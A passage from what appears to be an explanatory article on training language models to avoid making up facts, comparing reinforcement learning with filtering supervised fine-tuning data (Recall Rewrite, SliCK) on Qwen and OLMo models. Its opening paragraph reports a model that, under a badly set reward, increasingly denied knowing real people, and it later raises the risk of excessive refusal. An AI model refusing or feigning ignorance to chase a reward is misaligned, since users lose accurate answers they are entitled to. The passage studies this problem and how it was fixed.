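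kalomaze's blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* shows the same failure on a small scale. kalomaze trained Qwen3 8B to stop making up details about invented researchers. The first attempt used unequal numbers of real and invented people and set no upper limit on the reward, and the model increasingly denied knowing real people. Balancing the two groups and aiming for the typical score of a good answer, rather than the highest possible score, fixed this. But the real people were famous, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat people who are real but obscure.

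Reinforcement learning still requires finding out what the student model knows. The developer has to sample several answers to each question and check them against a reference, which is much the same work as SliCK. However, the developer can do this on a separate set of questions and leave the SFT data unsorted.

### Whether filtering is still worthwhile

The OLMo results provide no evidence that later training stages make filtering unnecessary. On WildHalu, SFT on 3,467 Recall Rewrite examples produced a higher share of supported claims than OLMo's full sequence of training stages. On biographies, the full sequence did better, with more true claims as well as more refusals.

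The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct model is stronger evidence for later training. On biographies, 60.5 per cent of its claims were supported, compared with 56.2 per cent for Recall Rewrite on the same base model. The two refused about equally often (243 and 252 times), but the official model made 6,100 true claims and the Recall Rewrite model made 2,561. But the official model's developers used different and far more extensive training, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of that training helped.

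Filtering and later training stages could also complement each other. A reward for abstaining discourages guesses but doesn't directly protect facts that SFT has already damaged, and a model trained on filtered data might still know more when reinforcement learning starts. But the two might mostly prevent the same errors, and combining them might make the model refuse too often. Becker and colleagues did not apply DPO or reinforcement learning to a model trained on Recall Rewrite data, and they leave open whether the gains would add up.
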